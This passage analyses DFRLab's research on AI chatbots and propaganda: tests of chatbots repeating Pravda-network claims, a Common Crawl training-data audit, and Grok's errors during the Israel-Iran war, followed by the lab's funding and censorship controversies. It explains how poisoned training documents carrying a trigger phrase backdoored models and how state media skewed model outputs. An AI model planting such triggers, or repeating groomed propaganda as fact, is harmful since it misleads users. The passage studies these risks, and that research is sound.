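A few days earlier, NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. It presented each claim in three ways: as an innocent question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six responses linked directly to false stories on Pravda sites.

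NewsGuard's famous 33% figure doesn't describe ordinary use. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation, and NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution. But other prompts also produced misinformation. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

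The main academic reply found much less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, using four instances of each chatbot in each of two locations. Only 21 of the 416 responses (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 responses (8%), almost all from Copilot, and only four of those used the link to back up a falsehood.

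They attributed the failures to data voids, subjects with so little reliable information that a search returns whatever exists. The chatbots referred to Pravda almost exclusively in response to narrow questions that closely matched its stories, such as questions about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, the sites would have come up for broad questions too.

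That last step is doubtful, because a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will be most prominent where few others have written anything, so deliberate flooding ought to work first on narrow questions too. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, which makes the two explanations compatible. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void artificially. Their sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 responses are 32 answers to each of 13 questions. Their stronger point is that users are exposed only if they ask something specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail.

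More recent results are fairly reassuring. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard helped write 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims and put them to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They also failed to challenge a claim less often than search engines did. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

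The 33% and 25% results from the two NewsGuard exercises aren't comparable, because the 2026 test had no malign prompts, used different claims, counted muddled answers as failures and was in English only. NewsGuard's audits of false news claims in general don't show a steady improvement. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rate of 18% in August 2024 and 35% a year later, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28% in January 2026.

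Individual failures still fit the data-void pattern. Decode39 reported a NewsGuard test in which Anthropic's Claude repeated a false claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians a month dying while crossing the Tisza River to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites had amplified the claim. Ukrainian officials reported 70 deaths on all the country's borders since February 2022.

### The Common Crawl audit

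All of these tests questioned finished chatbots, so they mostly measure retrieval. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* examined training data by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers widely use as raw material for training language models. Common Crawl releases a new crawl of roughly two billion pages each month.

The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab attributes the increase partly to the site giving crawlers a full directory of its pages, though any publisher that wants to appear in search results does the same.

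Despite the dramatic growth, the 40,000 pages would make up only one page in 50,000 even if they were all in a single crawl. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from openly state-controlled Russian media in FineWeb, a filtered collection drawn from Common Crawl between 2013 and 2025. That is about 200 times as many, although it includes repeat captures of the same articles.

The lab then looked for signs that a model had absorbed propaganda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If an article appeared many times in a model's training data, the model may assign such high probability to each successive word that it reproduces the text.

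| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RT article on alleged US "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost verbatim |
| Press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, 2023 | Readable text | Reproduced almost verbatim |
| RRN, a site the lab attributes to Doppelganger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Ordinary pages from Glassbridge | Empty pages | Not reproduced |
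| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. The pages that failed load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running that code. The CGTN release was on pages that don't need JavaScript to show their text, some of them on Glassbridge sites. But the lab's screenshot credits PR Newswire, a commercial distributor, so Llama may have learned the text somewhere other than Glassbridge.

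The lab concluded that training data "has already been compromised". For Pravda, it showed only that the network's articles had entered Common Crawl. Llama's knowledge ends in December 2023, almost a year before Common Crawl had even 38 English Pravda articles, and the lab acknowledges that it couldn't properly test whether the model had absorbed the network's content. The RRN result also shows that thousands of pages can be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model. The propaganda the lab did find in the model came from two openly state-run broadcasters.

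A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't show that it treats the article as true. A model can complete the RT story word for word and still say, when asked, that the biolabs claim is false. The lab didn't report asking models about the claim. Text that a model can't recite may still have influenced its answers.

The lab cited an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2025 with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of "very large" models. The experiment's finding was much narrower. The researchers added documents to the training data that contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produced gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

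Nothing else in the training data contradicted what the models learned to produce after that phrase, whereas a great many pages contradict a false claim about Ukraine. The study didn't test whether documents could change what a model treats as true, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. The Llama model in the lab's audit is about 31 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. The study is a good reason to take small numbers of documents seriously, but it doesn't show that 40,000 Pravda pages will change what a model states about the war.

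Much better evidence for the training route comes from China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. To look for a cause, they searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset and matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, to articles that the state had scripted or promoted. They then trained a small open model further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects had a weaker effect.

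There, a government shapes most of what people write about politics in a language, which is very different from running a spam network in English. If Pravda has a similar effect anywhere, it will probably be in languages with little text online, as the lab also suspects. State media of all kinds already supply 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the data Li and colleagues examined.

The lab recommends that developers filter known propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers did this by blacklisting domains and also filtering subjects on which Russian law suppresses dissent. Blacklists alone would miss a lot, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain. Other sites had copied the rest. Filtering by subject catches more copies but may also remove independent Russian writing on those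 subjects.

### Grok during the Israel-Iran war

Retrieval is hardest when events move faster than reporting. In March 2025, X let all its users query Grok, xAI's chatbot, from within a thread, and many began using it to check posts. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines how Grok performed as a fact-checker when the two countries went to war that June.

Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. The lab used another language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out the nearly 130,000 related to the conflict, then sorted them by topic. Almost half were about misinformation and verification, so people were using Grok as a fact-checker.

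The study's subtitle, which says that an analysis of over 100,000 posts revealed inaccurate verifications, is easy to misread. The lab used the large sample to measure what Grok's posts were about, but didn't check 130,000 answers for accuracy. Its error rate comes from a single video.

That video was AI-generated and showed a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv. It had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies, which sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that didn't appear in the video. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34% if it includes replies that accepted the damage but named another airport.

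The note appeared by 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok was citing it a minute later. Grok cited it 67 times in all and became more accurate, although some replies still treated the video as real. Retrieval helped in this case because somebody had supplied a correction for Grok to find. It did harm with a second fake video, of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, because Grok found accurate reports of real Iranian strikes from CNN and other outlets and took them as evidence that the footage was real.

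Another viral post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said that it couldn't verify this. One reason for the difference may be that a search could address the written rumour, whereas the airport video required Grok to judge the pictures. Two or three examples aren't enough to tell, and the lab chose them because they had gone viral. The 31% figure is good evidence that Grok was unreliable on one important fake, but it isn't Grok's error rate for the war.

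Grok has changed since then. It was one of the six chatbots that NPR tested in July 2026, and the three-quarters debunking rate NPR reported is an average over all six. The test used typed questions about claims that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, which are easier to assess than a new video in the first hours of a war.

### The Talarico video

A case from the 2026 US midterms came closer to those conditions. A video appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

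The next morning, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, recounts the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (November 2026) and argues that chatbots gave the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

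Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the content, but less than a day had passed, so they almost certainly retrieved it rather than learned it in training. She also notes that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. A video meant for people on X would have filled the same data void. NewsGuard's question was also hard, because the video did accuse Talarico and a correct answer had to add that the accusation was fabricated. It is unknown how many voters asked a chatbot about it that morning.

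A published correction was only just becoming available on 21 October, the day of NewsGuard's test. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) came out that day with a denial from the real man whose identity the video had used. Corrections don't always solve the problem, however. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content circulating online and got misinformation both before and after publishing their own articles about it.

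## Criticism of the lab's funding, errors and ties to platforms and governments

Critics have asked who pays for the lab's work and who gains from it. In 2018 Facebook formed a partnership with the lab to study election interference. The company also made a donation that put it at the top of the Atlantic Council's donor list, alongside the British government. The partnership gave the lab early access to some networks that Facebook was about to remove, including The BL, but Facebook was also funding researchers who might have reason to criticise it.

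The Atlantic Council reports donations in ranges rather than exact sums. The figures below come from its *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023), *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) and *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

| Donor | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US State Department | $1 million or more | $1 million or more | $1 million or more |
| US Defense Department | $1 million or more | $1 million or more | $1 million or more |
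| British government | $1 million or more | $1 million or more | $500,000–999,999, plus a second entry of $100,000–249,999 |
| Meta (Facebook's parent) | Not in the top band | $1 million or more | $100,000–249,999 |

Meta's giving therefore fell by at least three-quarters between 2023 and 2025. Amazon's cloud business and Google both gave more than Meta in 2025, Amazon's in the $500,000–999,999 band and Google in the one below it. Microsoft was in the same band as Meta. Among arms makers, Saab gave at least $500,000, Northrop Grumman and General Atomics at least $250,000 each, and Lockheed Martin and RTX at least $100,000 each. The top band also included the embassy of the United Arab Emirates and System Capital Management, the holding company of the Ukrainian billionaire Rinat Akhmetov. Five anonymous donors together gave at least $1.75 million.

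All these sums went to the council as a whole, and the lists don't show how much reached the lab, so it's hard to tell how the US funding cuts of 2025 affected it. The lab had received grants from the Global Engagement Center (GEC), the State Department's now-closed office for countering foreign propaganda. The State Department was still in the council's top band for 2025, but that band has no upper limit, so a fall from $10 million to $1 million wouldn't show. The money could also have been for other programs, or a late payment on an older grant.

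The Atlantic Council's *Help shape the future* page describes the council as "independent, nonpartisan". Its policy on intellectual independence requires donors to accept that the council controls the content and conclusions of the work they sponsor. The policy helps protect findings from being rewritten by donors, but it does much less to protect the choice of subject, which is what critics mostly worry about. Graham Brookie, the lab's director, has defended its GEC grants by saying that they had "an exclusively international focus". His defence answers the complaint that the lab used federal money to monitor Americans, but it is also an admission that the grants came with a set field of study.

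### Do donors shape the choice of cases?

Critics infer that the lab investigates its donors' enemies and leaves its donors alone, but its AI work doesn't support this for technology companies. The lab reported that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini sent users to Pravda sites without a warning, and it used Meta's Llama as its main example of a model that had absorbed state propaganda. However, its long study of Grok's errors concerned a company that isn't on the donor list. The Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker provides mixed evidence. In it, the lab found that technology companies supported their accusations better than US agencies did, but both groups include donors.

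The inference looks stronger for governments. When the lab's AI cases named a foreign state, it was nearly always Russia or China, and none of the lab's AI cases was about a covert operation by the United States, Britain or the Emirates. But the lab was already working on Russia in 2016, before the Facebook gift, and Russia runs many operations, so a researcher with no donors might end up with a similar list.

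The United States and governments friendly to it also run covert campaigns. In August 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of fake accounts that promoted American interests abroad, and Meta later linked it to people associated with the US military. They could study it because Twitter and Meta had given them the data. Such access may well affect the choice of cases more than donations do, since investigators can't study a network they don't know exists. Testing the critics' inference properly would require a list of the leads the lab turned down, which the lab doesn't publish.

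### The 40,000 accounts

The lab did follow a lead about India, a partner of the United States, but it went badly. On 8 June 2021 an analyst at the lab sent Twitter a list of about 40,000 accounts that its researchers suspected of inauthentic behaviour and promoting Hindu nationalism. The lab thought they might be "paid employees or possibly volunteers" of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, spot-checked some and replied that "virtually all appear to be real people".

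The exchange became public through the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on internal documents that Elon Musk made available to selected journalists after buying the company. In *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists*, the journalist Matt Taibbi (2023) wrote that the list was full of ordinary Americans, many of whom had no connection to India. One described himself as "just a Reagan Republican here in CT". Another, who had emigrated from Castro's Cuba, called the list un-American. Taibbi acknowledged that a third party had prepared the documents and might have left material out.

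Brookie replied that the list came from a former researcher and that the lab hadn't published it "because we lacked confidence in its findings". That is a fair defence of the lab's publishing standards, but the lab had still sent the list to the one company that could suspend the accounts. If Roth had trusted it, thousands of people might have lost their accounts because of work the lab considered too weak to publish. Brookie's statement doesn't make clear whether the lab had doubts before it emailed the list or only after Roth replied.

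Taibbi then asked whether Brookie had passed on these doubts to Reuters, which Taibbi said had based a story on the research. This claim is doubtful, because the story he linked to dates from April 2019, two years before the email, and covers Facebook's removal of accounts linked to Pakistan's military and to the Congress party, the BJP's main rival. The same researcher may have contributed to both pieces of work, but the story could have been based on the list the lab later sent only if much of that list already existed.

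### How real people end up on such a list

Taibbi didn't report how the researcher had chosen the accounts. But lists of this size usually come from a rule applied by computer, such as picking every account that follows or retweets enough of the same people. If the accounts it is meant to find are rare, a rule like this can classify almost every account correctly and still produce a list made up mostly of mistakes.

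In a hypothetical example, 10 million accounts post about a subject, and 5,000 of them belong to a covert operation. A rule that catches 90% of the operation's accounts and wrongly flags only 0.4% of the others would flag 4,500 accounts from the operation and nearly 40,000 innocent ones, so about nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. That share rises as the operation gets smaller relative to the total number of accounts.

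Americans could have got onto the list through follow-back groups, whose members agree to follow anyone who follows them. A conservative in Connecticut could easily end up sharing hundreds of contacts with BJP supporters in Delhi this way. The overlap would be evidence only of a habit of following people back.

Roth's check also has limits. He didn't say how many accounts he looked at. If he had picked 50 at random and found no fakes, up to about 6% of the list, or 2,400 accounts, could still plausibly have been fake. A test for fake accounts would miss coordination among real people, such as supporters paid by a party to post, and the lab's own description allowed for volunteers. The check is therefore good evidence that the list was unfit for enforcement, but weaker evidence that it contained no BJP campaign.

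The lab wasn't alone in making this mistake. Taibbi also described a GEC list of about 5,500 supposedly Chinese accounts, which included Western government accounts and at least three CNN employees. Roth called it "a total crock". When staff asked Roth in 2017 whether anyone could detect "Russian fingerprints" in Twitter's public data, he said that people could make inferences but that the short answer was no. This is a serious objection to open-source work on accounts, because outsiders can't see the login addresses and devices that platforms can. It has less force against the lab's studies of websites, because domain and hosting records are public.

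Comparison groups, like the control outlets in the lab's 2026 study of Armenia, are a partial remedy. Checking a few hundred ordinary American conservatives in the same way would probably have exposed the problem with the 40,000 accounts before anyone emailed Twitter.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Taibbi and others also made a more serious charge, that the lab had helped the US government censor its own citizens. The charge concerns the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a research consortium that tracked rumours about the 2020 US election. The Stanford Internet Observatory ran it with the lab, Graphika and the University of Washington. Its analysts recorded each rumour as a "ticket", investigated it, and sometimes told platforms about posts that seemed to break their rules.

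On 6 November 2023 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report on the EIP, *The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats*. They argued that the federal government had used universities and other outside groups to censor speech that it couldn't lawfully censor itself. One of their main documents was an email from Brookie, which Fox News dates to 31 July 2020. He wrote that "we just set up an election integrity partnership at the request of DHS/CISA". CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

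At a hearing that month, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), the journalist Michael Shellenberger testified that CISA had created the EIP and violated the First Amendment. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had already said in her opening statement that there was no evidence of collusion. She said that 29 witnesses from government and the platforms had denied it in closed-door testimony that Republicans wouldn't release.

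The EIP gave a different account in its final report in March 2021, writing that the idea came from four students whom the Stanford observatory had funded to do volunteer internships at CISA. This account and Brookie's email could both be true if the students had the idea and officials then encouraged it. But "at the request of" is a strong phrase, and Brookie, the director of a member organisation, used it at the time, before anyone was attacking the partnership. His email is good evidence that CISA had a part in starting the EIP, but not that CISA chose which posts the EIP reported or that anyone removed a post because CISA wanted it gone. Donald Trump was also president when the EIP began, which makes a plot against his supporters harder to believe, though officials can act against a president's wishes.

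### How much did the platforms remove?

The rebuttal comes mainly from Renée DiResta, who helped lead the EIP. She has an interest in the outcome because she was a defendant in the resulting litigation and Taibbi had attacked her earlier work at the company New Knowledge. But her figures come largely from documents that the EIP or its opponents have published, so others can check them.

In *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) wrote that the EIP handled 639 tickets within its remit and that its own analysts, mainly Stanford undergraduates, opened most of them. Platforms took no detectable action on 65% of the web addresses the EIP reported. They labelled 21%, removed 13% and partly blocked 1%. She added that the removals were mainly for clear violations, such as phishing and fake official accounts.

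At the hearing, Shellenberger used the same data to say that platforms had acted on 35% of the reported addresses, which is the sum of the last three figures. The two sides therefore agree on the numbers but disagree about labels, which make up three-fifths of the 35%. A label adds a comment to a post but leaves it up, which is very different from deleting it. Labels weren't always harmless, though, because some platforms also showed labelled posts to fewer people. The removal rate of 13% is low for a censorship operation, but the platforms' freedom to ignore reports doesn't settle whether officials should have had any role in sending them.

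### The “GEC Files”

The dispute resumed on 21 August 2026, when Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released documents she called the "GEC Files". Rogers wrote that the EIP "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation" and that the GEC was "heavily involved". She argued that the GEC, which could work only on foreign propaganda, had used the EIP to target Americans' posts.

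According to DiResta, the GEC submitted 15 tickets, about 2% of the total, and the House committee had already published them in 2023. Thirteen of the 15 named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as RT or Sputnik. The EIP's analysts raised nine with technology companies and ignored the other six. None contained a government request to remove anything.

Rogers relied heavily on one ticket that did concern Americans, about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed what to do after the election. The GEC analyst who filed it had found the posts while looking for foreign amplification. The analyst wrote that possible links to Americans prevented any further investigation, and that the material was "ripe for foreign proxy media amplification". Three days later the same analyst reported that Sputnik was spreading the claims.

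Rogers considered this ticket a serious breach of the GEC's foreign mandate. She has a point, because a US official did send domestic political posts to a group that was in contact with the platforms, and the stated reason was something foreign media might do later. The later Sputnik ticket makes the analyst's explanation more believable, but it doesn't change what the first ticket contained. However, this was a single ticket, and Rogers overstated its scale. She cited 475,581 tweets the EIP had "tracked" on the subject. DiResta explained that this number was calculated after the election to measure how widely the story had spread. Nobody had sent those tweets to Twitter for removal.

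DiResta's analysis does much less to answer the question that Brookie's email raised. The email concerned CISA, but the fifteen mostly foreign tickets came from the GEC, which belonged to a different department (State), so they can't show how much influence CISA had.

### The court cases

Courts have so far rejected attempts to hold the EIP's researchers liable, mostly without deciding whether the government acted properly. In *Missouri v. Biden*, two states and several social media users sued federal officials over pressure on platforms. Judge Terry Doughty granted a broad injunction in July 2023. The Fifth Circuit then removed the State Department from the injunction, as DiResta noted, finding "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship, but it added CISA that October.

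The Supreme Court threw out the injunction in June 2024, by six votes to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms acting on their own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. The court therefore didn't rule on whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

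*Hines v. Stamos* targeted the researchers themselves. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, brought it on behalf of Jill Hines, a health activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit. Doughty dismissed it in the summer of 2026. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), a strongly partisan account on the researchers' side, stressed that the same judge had earlier ruled against the government. Hines appealed, and *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) reported that the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 November. Republican presidents had appointed all three judges on the panel.

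This case was also decided on standing and jurisdiction, but it weakens the critics' argument more than *Murthy* did, because the plaintiffs had obtained documents from the defendants and, by DiResta's account, still couldn't show that the EIP had caused any platform to restrict their posts. The EIP may still have affected other people's posts, and 13% of the reported addresses were removed.

The investigations and lawsuits still did the researchers serious harm. Stanford spent at least a million dollars on them, according to DiResta, and its observatory has closed. The lab is still a target. America First Legal (2026) is seeking federal records that mention the lab, EU DisinfoLab and other groups alongside words such as "misinformation", and included the request in a court filing in February.
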